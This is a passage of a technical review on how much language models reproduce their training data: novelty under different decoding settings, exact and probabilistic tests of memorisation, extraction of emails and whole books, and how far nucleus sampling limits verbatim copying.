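A temperature slightly above 1 copies at the rate closest to that of human text from after the cutoff, followed by pure sampling. Nucleus sampling copies about twice as much as that text at p = 0.95 and three times as much at p = 0.85. Every setting in the table copies far less than the human text in the validation set.

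Under pure sampling, the mean also rose with model size, from 4.18 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 6.19 for the largest. The 410-million-parameter model had a mean of 4.61, almost the same as the later human text. The setting that matches people on this measure is therefore specific to Pythia-12B, and a larger model might need a higher temperature to match them.

### The choice of human text

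The validation set comes from the same sources as the training data, and much of it also appears there. Of the 500 validation documents, 2.4% matched the training data in full, 13.6% shared a run of 100 tokens with it and 25.0% shared a run of 50. In a fully duplicated document of 1,000 tokens, the copied context length rises from 1 to 1,000 and averages about 500. The 12 fully duplicated documents therefore contribute about 12 tokens to the mean of 29.94.

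Merrill and colleagues estimated how long a match could plausibly be by chance. They assumed that at 90% of positions no token has a probability above 2^(−1.8), or about 0.29. A given run of n tokens then has a probability of at most 2^(−1.62n), and the Pile has about 334 billion places where it could occur, so

P(chance match of n tokens) ≤ 334 × 10⁹ × 2^(−1.62n)

The bound falls below 1 at 24 tokens and below 0.001 at 30. Matches much longer than that are almost certainly duplicates, quotations or boilerplate. The researchers say the assumption may be strong, but the validation set exceeds the bound by a wide margin and the later human text does not.

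The later text consists of Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date, taken from a newer collection called Dolma. The Pile cannot contain whole copies of these documents, so they are a better sample of independent writing. However, later text can still repeat older wording. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a Wikipedia page on submissions for the 98th Academy Awards, which an editor created in January 2026 with text almost identical to that of the pages for earlier years.

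A bigger weakness is that the later text covers only two kinds of writing, while Pythia, generating without a prompt, can produce any kind of document in the Pile. Many of the runs it copied were software licences and boilerplate code. One was a 64-token passage of the Apache licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile, and another was a block of Linux header imports that occurs about 213,000 times. Programmers paste the same lines into their files, so a human sample that included code would probably have a higher mean. Part of the gap between 4.74 and 6.19 may therefore reflect the kinds of document Pythia writes.

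### What the mean hides

The mean copied context length depends heavily on a few very long copies. A copied run of L tokens has lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on up to L, which add up to about L²/2. Spread over 500 texts of 1,000 tokens, that raises the mean by about

(L / 1,000)²

A copied run of 10 tokens adds 0.0001 to the mean, a run of 100 adds 0.01 and a run of 900 adds 0.81. The difference of 3.5 between pure sampling and nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 could therefore come from four or five texts that each contain a copied run of 900 tokens. Merrill and colleagues report the longest match for each setting but not the number of long matches.

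This probably explains why the means don't fall steadily as p rises. They fall from 15.02 at p = 0.85 to 8.85 at 0.9, then rise to 9.69 at 0.95. One fully copied text could produce that rise, so the ranking of neighbouring settings is unreliable. The gap between pure sampling and the later human text is harder to attribute to a few texts, because it would take about ten runs as long as the longest one found under pure sampling.

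The share of n-grams that do not occur in the training data is less sensitive to extremes, because a copied run counts only in proportion to its length. The mean copied context length equals the number of n-grams that do occur in the data, summed over every n, divided by the number of tokens. In the "lloyd" example, four single characters, two pairs and one triple occur in the data, so the mean is 7/5 = 1.4.

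| Source of the text | New 10-grams | New 100-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from after the cutoff | 98% | 100% |
| Pure sampling | 93% | 99% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 71% | 98% |
| Greedy decoding | 69% | 100% |

About one in 50 of the 10-grams in the later human text occurs in the Pile, compared with one in 14 under pure sampling and nearly one in three under greedy decoding. Merrill and colleagues plot the same measure for nucleus sampling without giving percentages. Their curves show more copying under nucleus sampling than in the later human text at every point, so the extra copying is not confined to a few extreme texts.

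Pythia produces more long copies than people do, but its short n-grams are more often new. Under pure sampling, 8% of its bigrams were new, compared with 5% in the later human text, and it became less novel than people only beyond four tokens, which is also the median length of a match. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this.) Raising the temperature to 1.1 brings the mean close to the human figure, but probably by adding unusual word pairs that offset the long copies. The longest match at that temperature was still 375 tokens, compared with 66 for people.

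### The greedy figure describes one text

Without a prompt, greedy decoding writes the same text every time, so its mean of 8.40 describes a single text, whose longest match was 19 tokens. That mean is lower than the mean for any of the three nucleus settings, but one text is weak evidence that greedy decoding copies less. Nucleus sampling wrote 500 different texts, and at each of the three thresholds at least one of them reproduced 900 tokens or more.

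A single text is weak evidence of how often greedy decoding would copy a long passage. Beam search, which also wrote only one text per setting, shows how much the result depends on chance. With four partial texts, its output had a mean of 9.17 and a longest match of 18. With eight, it had a mean of 192.03 and contained 408 consecutive tokens from the training data. When Merrill and colleagues gave the model the openings of different training documents, beam search still reduced novelty, but the result with eight partial texts was no longer so extreme.

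The greedy text may also have looped, as most of GPT-2's greedy passages did. Looped text can be counted as original if it doesn't appear in the training data. Merrill and colleagues point out that even "n-gram" written four times in a row did not occur in Dolma, so it would count as a new 4-gram.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

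| | *Infini-gram* | Merrill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 70B, with unpublished training data | Pythia-12B, trained on the Pile |
| Start of each text | First 50 tokens of a validation document | Nothing |
| Nucleus threshold p | 0.8 | 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Human text | Validation set, equal shares from 22 sources | Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the cutoff |
| Near-copies of the human text in the index | Removed | Left in |
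| Tokeniser | Llama 2's | GPT-NeoX's |
| Mean copied context length of the human text | About 8 | 4.74 |

Neither paper tests which of these differences matters, but I infer that the human text is the most likely cause. The *Infini-gram* sample has a mean of about 8 because it includes code, legal texts and other formulaic writing. Pythia's means under nucleus sampling are only slightly higher, at 8.85 for p = 0.9 and 9.69 for p = 0.95. The comparison is rough because the tokenisers differ. Still, it suggests that Merrill and colleagues might also have found nucleus sampling close to people if they had used the other paper's human text.

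Removing near-copies could also have hidden some of Llama 2's copying. The prompts were openings of validation documents, and the filter had deleted training documents that closely matched those documents. If Llama 2 had memorised one of the validation documents from the web and recited the rest, much of the copy would not have been found in the index. The filtering makes the human baseline fairer, but it removes the passages that the prompts were most likely to bring out.

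The prompts themselves, however, probably increased copying. When Merrill and colleagues started Pythia with the first 100 tokens of a training document, the mean match length rose from 6.19 to 7.56 tokens and the longest match from 376 to 976, while the median stayed the same. Prompts from documents outside the training data may have a weaker effect. The narrower nucleus in the *Infini-gram* experiment should also increase copying, which would bring the output closer to a human sample with more overlap.

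### Novelty at the expense of quality

The earlier study *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) also found that nucleus sampling copies about as much as people do. It tested 12 decoding settings on the four sizes of GPT-2 and on three models trained on a much smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. It scored each word by the length of the shortest new n-gram ending there, which is one more than the length of the longest copied n-gram ending there, and capped the score at 5. Of the settings tried on GPT-2, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 came closest to human web text, with an average score of 4.41 against 4.47 for the human text.

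Because of the cap, this comparison measures only short-range novelty. A word at the end of a thousand-word copy scores 5, the same as a word at the end of a four-word match. McCoy and colleagues introduced the cap because long copies would otherwise dominate the average. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words when it sampled from the top 40 tokens. When the models copied 100 words or more, the passage usually occurred many times in the training data, in one case 176,424 times.

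They also found that raising p, k or the temperature made text more novel but lower in quality. They had too many settings for human judges to rate, so they estimated quality from perplexity under a different model. This is a weak proxy because repetitive text also has low perplexity, but later work with a more direct measure found a similar trade-off.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, had the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model complete children's stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with odd household objects, at five temperatures. For each output they calculated originality o, the share of n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data. GPT-4o rated quality q, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They combined the two as a harmonic mean:

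novelty = 2qo / (q + o)

This is close to 0 whenever either quality or originality is, so neither a recited masterpiece nor original gibberish scores well. The results for the stories, with 5-grams, were:

| Temperature | Quality | New 5-grams | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 29.8% | 0.403 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | 32.1% | 0.437 |
| 1.0 | 0.766 | 37.4% | 0.477 |
| 1.5 | 0.564 | 47.8% | 0.459 |
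| 2.0 | 0.284 | 54.9% | 0.302 |

Originality rose with each increase in temperature, while quality collapsed above a temperature of 1, so the combined score rose and then fell. The best temperature was about 1.5 for the poetry and between 0.75 and 1.0 for the practical problems. It also depends on n-gram length, since the stories scored best at 1.5 with 4-grams. No single temperature seems to give the best balance.

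The human baseline is a problem here as well. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that models write less novel text than people, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories. People wrote the reference poetry and published it on websites, but only 36% of its 5-grams were new to OLMo's training data, compared with 41% for OLMo's poetry at a temperature of 1, possibly because some of the human poems are in that data. OLMo's poetry scored lower overall because its quality was lower, at 0.394 against 0.626 for the human poems.

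Post-training raised both quality and originality on all three tasks. Earlier research had found that it reduced originality. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ because the earlier work searched a large collection of web text, while they searched the models' own training data.

New wording is also a poor sign of creativity. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, professional writers judged thousands of phrases from *New Yorker* fiction and from stories by OLMo models. They judged phrases in the most novel quarter not creative about 91% of the time, meaning that the phrase failed to make sense, fit its context or seem original. In the human stories, phrases with rarer wording were just as likely to fit their context as any others. In the stories by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, each additional standard deviation of novelty lowered the odds of a good fit by about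 38%. Some of the model's novel phrases are evidently mistakes, and a higher temperature would probably add more. Raising the temperature until the model copies at the same rate as people therefore may not make its writing more like theirs.

### Overlap with the web in ordinary use

People mostly use chat models that have had post-training, and they give them a prompt, whereas Pythia had no post-training and was given no prompt. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 3,696 ordinary requests, for example for a travel blog post or a tutorial, to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. They didn't know the training data, so they searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022 instead. They measured the share of output characters that lay in a string of at least 50 characters (about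 13 to 17 tokens by their conversion) found word for word in that text.

About 7% to 15% of the output met this criterion, depending on the model. The rates were similar in two public collections of real conversations with older models. The true overlap with the training data is probably higher, because the web data was incomplete.

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected short stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb that people had posted after the models' training cutoffs. More than half the human texts of each kind contained no such string, yet the film reviews had a mean overlap of over 7%. Of 135 reviews they examined that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, 101 were copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 were copies from other sites. A few plagiarists had raised the human mean, as duplicated documents had in the Pile's validation set, so the median again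 gives a better picture of ordinary writing.

Explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing, and the overlap for encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. News articles about events that the models had seen in training overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events, which suggests that the overlap comes from memorisation as well as shared phrasing. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and only about 0.01% contained a match of 1,000. In one of the longest matches, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

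The decoding method, by contrast, hardly mattered, as greedy decoding gave only marginally more overlap than a temperature of 0.7. This may be compatible with the strong effect on Pythia, because 0.7 is already a low temperature, and Pythia's share of new 10-grams also differed little between greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.5. Post-training may also have narrowed the chat models' distributions, so that lowering the temperature further changed few of their choices. The experiment did not include pure sampling, where Pythia's results suggest a difference would be most likely to appear.

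Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. Telling the models to write text that nobody could find online cut average overlap from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Even with that instruction, models occasionally reproduced 600 to 700 characters in a row.

Two studies from 2026 measured a narrower kind of copying in newer models. *StoryScope* (2026) compares stories by five models with paired human stories. Between 0.43% of stories (for Kimi K2.5) and 1.17% (for Gemini 3 Flash) shared a 13-gram with the human original beyond what unrelated human stories shared. Between 0.07% and 0.32% had overlaps of at least 30 consecutive tokens, along with several shorter ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that GPT models given the title and abstract of a 2019 conference paper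 did not reproduce the rest of it, although the paper was probably in their training data. Both studies looked for copies of one particular source, so they could have missed long passages repeated from elsewhere.

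## What greedy decoding shows and hides about memorised text

A model memorises text during training, and decoding does not change its weights. The inference in *Infini-gram* that greedy decoding could lead to over-memorisation can therefore only mean that greedy decoding reproduces more of what the model has memorised. That is hard to check, because the usual test for memorised text itself uses greedy decoding. The test misses some memorised passages and counts some that the model could have predicted without having seen them.

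### Memorisation, extraction and reproduction

A model has memorised a training passage if its weights give the passage a much higher probability than comparable text outside its training data. An output reproduces a training passage verbatim if it matches the passage token for token, whatever the cause. Extraction occurs when a model reproduces verbatim a passage it has memorised.

A model can reproduce text without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, gave a chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles and told it to repeat them. The model repeated them exactly for 70.1% of the articles in its training data and 70.6% of articles written after its training data ended. The words came from the prompt, so the matches are not evidence of memorisation.

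A model can also memorise text that it almost never produces. Suppose a model gives a 50-token training passage a probability of one in a million. That is an average of about 0.76 per token, compared with about 0.08 for the human text in the GPT-2 experiments, so the model has probably memorised the passage. Sampling would still take about a million attempts, on average, to produce it.

The strictest way to establish memorisation is to compare models that saw the passage with models that did not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition of this kind, called counterfactual memorisation:

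mem(x) = E[accuracy on x, for models trained with x] − E[accuracy on x, for models trained without x]

Each E is an average over models trained on different random subsets of the data. If models that never saw x complete it as well as models trained on it, the difference is zero and x does not count as memorised. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that estimating this difference requires training on the order of hundreds of models, which is infeasible for large language models.

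Researchers look for signs of memorisation in a single model, and how much they find depends on which signs they accept. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

### The standard test

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied the usual test to the GPT-Neo models and others in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave the model each passage from a sample of its training data without the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) and let it continue with greedy decoding. If the output matched the missing tokens exactly, they counted the passage as extractable. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model passes if it completes "My phone number is" with that number.

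Greedy decoding suits this test because it gives one output per prompt, so a researcher needs only one run per passage. Carlini and colleagues did not report experiments with random sampling because they wanted to find as much memorised text as they could, and McCoy and colleagues had found that random sampling makes text more novel. Even with one run per passage, testing the whole Pile on a model with 6 billion parameters would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they tested samples of it.

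Carlini and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with beam search, which searches more widely for probable text by keeping several partial texts at once. With 100 partial texts, beam search extracted just under 2 percentage points more on average, and 5.6 points more at most. The two methods gave the same output only 45% of the time, so most of the differences presumably fell on passages that neither method completed correctly. They concluded that the decoding method made no significant difference to their results. The comparison supports this for methods that search for probable text, but it did not test sampling, which chat systems usually use.

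The length of the prompt made a much bigger difference. In a sample weighted towards duplicated text, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A passage that fails the test may therefore pass with a longer prompt. The test also accepts only one ending, even if the prompt occurs in the training data with several. For passages that occur 100 times in the data, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected ending, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the data.

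Developers still use versions of this test. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which introduces a collection of European Portuguese web pages, applies one to AMALIA, a model trained partly on that collection. The researchers cut each document to at most 4,096 tokens, gave the model the first half and let it continue greedily. In more than 99% of cases, the output matched the real second half for at most six consecutive words. A score for shared short phrases, which does not depend on long unbroken matches, was also low. The paper concludes that memorisation is minimal. The results show that the model rarely recites these documents under greedy decoding, but they are weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because a model can have memorised most of a passage and still get one word wrong.

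### How one token defeats the greedy test

Suppose that a model gives 49 of the 50 tokens in a training passage a probability of 0.95 each. It gives the remaining token 0.3, and a rival token at the same step has 0.6. Greedy decoding takes the rival, so it produces the passage with probability 0. Pure sampling produces it with probability

0.95⁴⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 0.024

or about once in 41 attempts. The probability that it appears at least once in 100 attempts is

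1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

The training passage can even be more probable than the text greedy decoding produces instead, just as "New York" was more probable than "Paris for".

Hayes and colleagues found a real passage of this kind in the training data of Pythia 12B. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and compared its output with the next 50. The first 36 tokens of the real ending all ranked first, so greedy decoding reproduced them. The next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and its output never matched the training text again. With the correct token in place, all the remaining tokens of the real ending would have ranked first. With top-k sampling at k = 40 and temperature 1, the model produced the exact ending with a probability of 16.2%.

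Even so, turning the greedy output into the real ending took character edits equal to only 13.6% of the text's length. Other outputs were closer still. For a Wikipedia article about a Polish village, greedy decoding got nearly everything right but placed the village south-west of a nearby town instead of east of it. For an article about a Japanese handball player, it gave the year of the player's Olympics as 1984 instead of 1988. A test that requires an exact match counts both as failures.

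### Counting attempts

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a measure that depends on the number of attempts. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n independent attempts with the same prompt produce it at least once with a probability of at least p. (This p is a probability of success and has nothing to do with the threshold in nucleus sampling.) If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition is

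1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, which means n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The passage with the second-ranked token has q = 0.162, so 14 attempts give a 90% chance of seeing it. The passage in the invented example has q of about 0.024, so it takes about 95 attempts to reach the same chance. The greedy test is the special case in which n and p are both 1.

A researcher can compute q without sampling by feeding the whole passage to the model, reading off the probability of each token given the ones before it, applying the decoding method's cut-off, and multiplying the results. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 passages by generating 1,000 texts for each, and the two methods agreed.

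They then tested 10,000 emails from the Pile's Enron collection. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With top-k sampling, the share rose with the number of attempts, to a maximum of 9.04% for the smaller model and 16.07% for the larger one. The greedy test therefore missed more than four fifths of the emails that top-k sampling could eventually extract.

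Those maxima overstate the practical risk because they include passages that would take a very large number of attempts to extract. The greedy test can also overstate the risk when someone makes only a few attempts. To match the number of emails that greedy decoding extracted from Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 attempts if an email counts as extracted at a 50% chance of appearing, and more than 169 if it counts at 99.9%. Sampling will therefore usually reveal less memorised text than greedy decoding over a few attempts, but it can reveal more over hundreds.

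The greedy test can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is about the same size and also trained on the Pile. But top-k sampling extracted more emails from GPT-Neo than from Pythia at every number of attempts and every level of certainty that Hayes and colleagues tried.

### Near copies

The village and the handball player show that an exact-match rule misses copies too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* measures how much the rule misses by also counting endings that differ from the training text by at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. This is difficult because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than a trillion ways to change just two of 50 tokens. Estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling would take around 100,000 samples for each passage.

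The paper's method uses beam search instead. At each step it extends the 20 most probable partial texts with each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling would allow. It finishes with up to 800 candidate endings and their exact probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the candidates within five edits of the training text gives a lower bound on the chance of a near copy, and takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

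The search finds most of the probability because likely endings contain few tokens that the model does not rank first. A token ranked second or lower has a probability of at most 0.5, because the top token has at least as much. Ten such tokens would limit an ending's probability to 0.5¹⁰, just under 0.001. An ending with a probability of 0.001 or more can therefore contain at most nine of them, so it is likely to stay among the 20 best partial texts throughout.

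The researchers applied four versions of the test to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. They counted a passage as extracted under top-k sampling if its probability was at least 0.001.

| Test | Exact ending | At most five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Counting only exact copies missed about as many passages as using greedy decoding did. Together, the two restrictions missed about three quarters of the passages that the broadest test found. Rates on Wikipedia text from after the model's training cutoff were close to zero in all four tests.

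For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact ending. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different one with a probability of 14.8%, so the passage failed the exact greedy test. Together, the exact ending and the near copies had a probability of at least 71.6%. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the novel passed the test only when near copies counted, and 1,289 of those had no chance of appearing exactly under top-k sampling. Many of the differences are trivial, and in one of these passages the main one was the spacing around a dash.

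### Matches that are not memorised

A match shows memorisation only if the model would not have predicted the text without seeing it in training. Carlini and colleagues checked this by giving the same passages from the Pile to GPT-2 models, whose training data was a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Some of the 6% may be memorised text that occurs in both collections, but predictable passages clearly contribute to the score.

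Even a passage that occurs only once in the training data may be predictable. In a blog post, the Stanford AI Lab describes a list of medical abbreviations that Pythia 6.9B completes word for word. The exact text occurs once in the Pile, but a version of the model saved before training reached the passage completed it too, so the completion is not evidence that the model memorised the list in a single reading. The model had presumably learned what each abbreviation stands for from other medical texts, which left few likely ways to continue the list.

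Program code has the same problem. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares each model with a reference model that did not train on the code under test. The reference models also reproduced many of the functions nearly word for word, because their own training data contained similar code or because boilerplate is easy to predict. The study therefore counts a function as memorised only if the model under test reproduces it and the reference model does not. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) finds that the passages a small OLMo-2 model completes exactly are often licences and other boilerplate. To find out which of these passages the model can complete only after training on them, the study removes every exact copy of 1,000 of them from the training data.

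Short endings are especially unreliable evidence of memorisation. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri looked at the last ten tokens of 7,000 training passages. Pythia 6.9B ranked the right token first at all ten positions in 10.5% of passages, and missed at only one or two positions in another 18.7%. Chen and Shokri describe every passage with at least one miss, 89.5% of the total, as partially memorised, which seems too generous. A model that ranks the right token first half the time on any text would get about five out of ten right on an unseen passage, and most of the passages from the forum Hacker News had four to six misses. Even the passages with one or two misses weren't compared with results on unseen text, so we can't tell how many of them reflect memorisation.

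Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues made that comparison for the greedy test in a July 2026 paper. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue greedily for 10 or 50 more.

| Length of the ending | Exact matches, training text | Rate for unseen text |
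|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The 10-token test flagged unseen text about 24% as often as training text, so testing training text alone would have made the whole 7.54% look like memorisation. At 50 tokens, this problem almost disappears. The test flagged only 0.04% of unseen text, which was a single match, and inspection showed that this passage had been in the training data.

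The same paper also replaces the exact match with a probability, as Hayes and colleagues do, and uses the unseen passages to set a threshold for memorisation. The researchers choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, and no more than that share of unseen endings may exceed the threshold. A training ending counts as memorised only if its probability is above the threshold. A 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95, because a good model often gives ten ordinary tokens a high probability. For a 50-token ending, about 0.000009 was enough.

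After subtracting its false alarm rate of about 0.1%, the calibrated test counted 2.64% of the 50-token endings and 1.06% of the 10-token endings as memorised. The greedy test instead produced ten times as many matches for the short endings as for the long ones. Compared with the calibrated test, it overcounted memorised short endings and undercounted long ones, detecting less than a third as many of the latter.

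All this depends on how closely the unseen text matches the training text. Hayes and colleagues had also run a check of this kind, and found that 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing in 500,000 attempts. But their unseen emails came from a collection made for spam research and differ from the business correspondence in the Enron collection. Wikipedia articles from different years match each other more closely.

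### Measuring whole books

An average over random passages can hide a book that a model has memorised almost entirely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and computed the probability that the model would reproduce the second half exactly when given the first. They counted the second half as extracted if that probability was at least 0.001 under top-k sampling with k = 40, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. They then measured how much of the book's text lay in at least one extracted second half.

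In random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6%. Most of the 200 books showed little or no memorisation in most of the models. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The share depends on how likely an ending has to be:

| Llama 3.1 70B, share of the book in endings with a probability of at least | 1% | 10% | 50% |
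|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Models of similar size differed greatly in how much text they had memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Longer prompts again extracted more memorised text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens increased the extracted share for Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

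High probabilities for 50-token pieces do not guarantee that a model can reproduce a whole book, so the researchers tested this with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and ran beam search with eight partial texts, inserting the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. The output was a nearly exact copy of the whole novel, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Beam search is deterministic, so it gives the same copy on every run.

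To check for false positives, they tested the same model on a novel published in 2025. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no ending in it reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. The threshold of 0.001 was therefore very cautious, and the 2026 paper lowers it by pairing a book in Books3 with a newer one by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. The researchers removed passages in the newer book that quote older texts, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and used the highest probability among the remaining endings as the threshold for the older book.

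The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even the highest corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token, so text can pass when the model is far from certain of each token. By this standard, the share that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised was close to zero for Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, but 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*.

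A threshold taken from one comparison book is less reliable than one based on thousands of random passages, because another book by the same author might contain a more predictable sentence and so raise the threshold. The method also gives no false-positive rate. However, the results don't depend much on the exact threshold. When the researchers raised each threshold a hundred-thousandfold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of the Coates book still counted as memorised.

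In practice, sampling would never reveal most of this text. For a 95% chance of seeing an ending with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The 2026 paper uses the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the comparison and that someone could generate within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per prompt, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this definition, or 18.7% if near copies count.

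## How far sampling prevents word-for-word reproduction of training text

Chat systems sample, so a random draw at any step can pull the output away from a memorised passage. How much this protects against verbatim copying depends on the probability the model gives each token of the passage. Where that probability is high enough, nucleus sampling excludes every other token and so gives no protection.

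### When the nucleus holds one token

If the most likely token has a probability of at least p, the nucleus contains only that token, so nucleus sampling always picks it, as greedy decoding would.

Suppose a model has memorised a 50-token passage and, at every step, assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right token and 0.05 to one other token. The chance of reproducing the passage is the chance of drawing the right token at each step, raised to the 50th power.

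| Decoding method | Chance of the right token at each step | Chance of the whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 1 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.985 | 0.48 |
| Pure sampling | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.877 | 0.001 |

Pure sampling would reproduce the passage about once in 13 attempts, and nucleus sampling would do so every time. The cut-off that removes implausible tokens from ordinary text also removes the tokens that would break a copy. For a longer passage of 500 tokens with the same probabilities, pure sampling would succeed less than once in a hundred billion attempts, while nucleus sampling would still succeed every time. This may be why Pythia's longest matches reached 900 tokens or more under nucleus sampling but only 376 under pure sampling.

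Nucleus sampling can reproduce a passage that greedy decoding never would. In the earlier example, 49 tokens of the passage each have a probability of 0.95 and the remaining one has 0.3, while a wrong token at that step has 0.6. Greedy decoding therefore always fails, and pure sampling succeeds about once in 41 attempts. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 always picks the 49 likely tokens and keeps both candidates at the remaining step. This raises the correct token's probability there to 0.3/0.9, so nucleus sampling would reproduce the passage in one attempt out of three on average.

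Temperature changes how probable a token must be before the nucleus contains only that token. If a system applies a temperature of 0.7 and then a nucleus of 0.95, a token with one rival is certain to be chosen once its original probability reaches about 0.89. At 0.6, the temperature that DeepSeek publishes, the threshold is about 0.85. A high temperature raises the threshold. In the 50-token example, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the right token's probability to 0.877, so a nucleus of 0.9 applied afterwards includes the rival again. If the system applies the nucleus first, the rival is removed before the temperature is applied and cannot be chosen at any temperature.

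### An experiment with repeated files

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) tested whether nucleus sampling reduces memorised output from real models. They expected it to, because it can select tokens outside the memorised sequence, but found that it helped only modestly.

Nobody knows exactly how often each text occurs in most training collections, so researchers built their own. They took about 500,000 files from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages without duplicates, and repeated some of them. They chose 280 files for each number of copies from 2 to 30, 8,120 in all. They then fine-tuned two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, on one pass through this collection. In the main test, they gave a model the first 150 tokens of a repeated file and counted the file as memorised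 only if the model's continuation matched the original exactly. With greedy decoding, the smaller model reproduced 40% of the repeated files and the larger one 43%.

They then repeated the test with nucleus sampling at p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Sampling at p = 0.2 is close to greedy decoding, because the most likely token in a memorised text rarely has a probability below 0.2.

| Model | Copies in the training data | Reproduced exactly, p = 0.2 | Reproduced exactly, p = 0.8 |
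|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 15 | 10% | 4% |
| 125 million parameters | 20 | 69% | 37% |
| 125 million parameters | 25 | 97% | 78% |
| 350 million parameters | 25 | 93% | 84% |

The wider nucleus prevented more than half of the copies at 15 repetitions, but only about a fifth at 25 in the smaller model and a tenth in the larger one.

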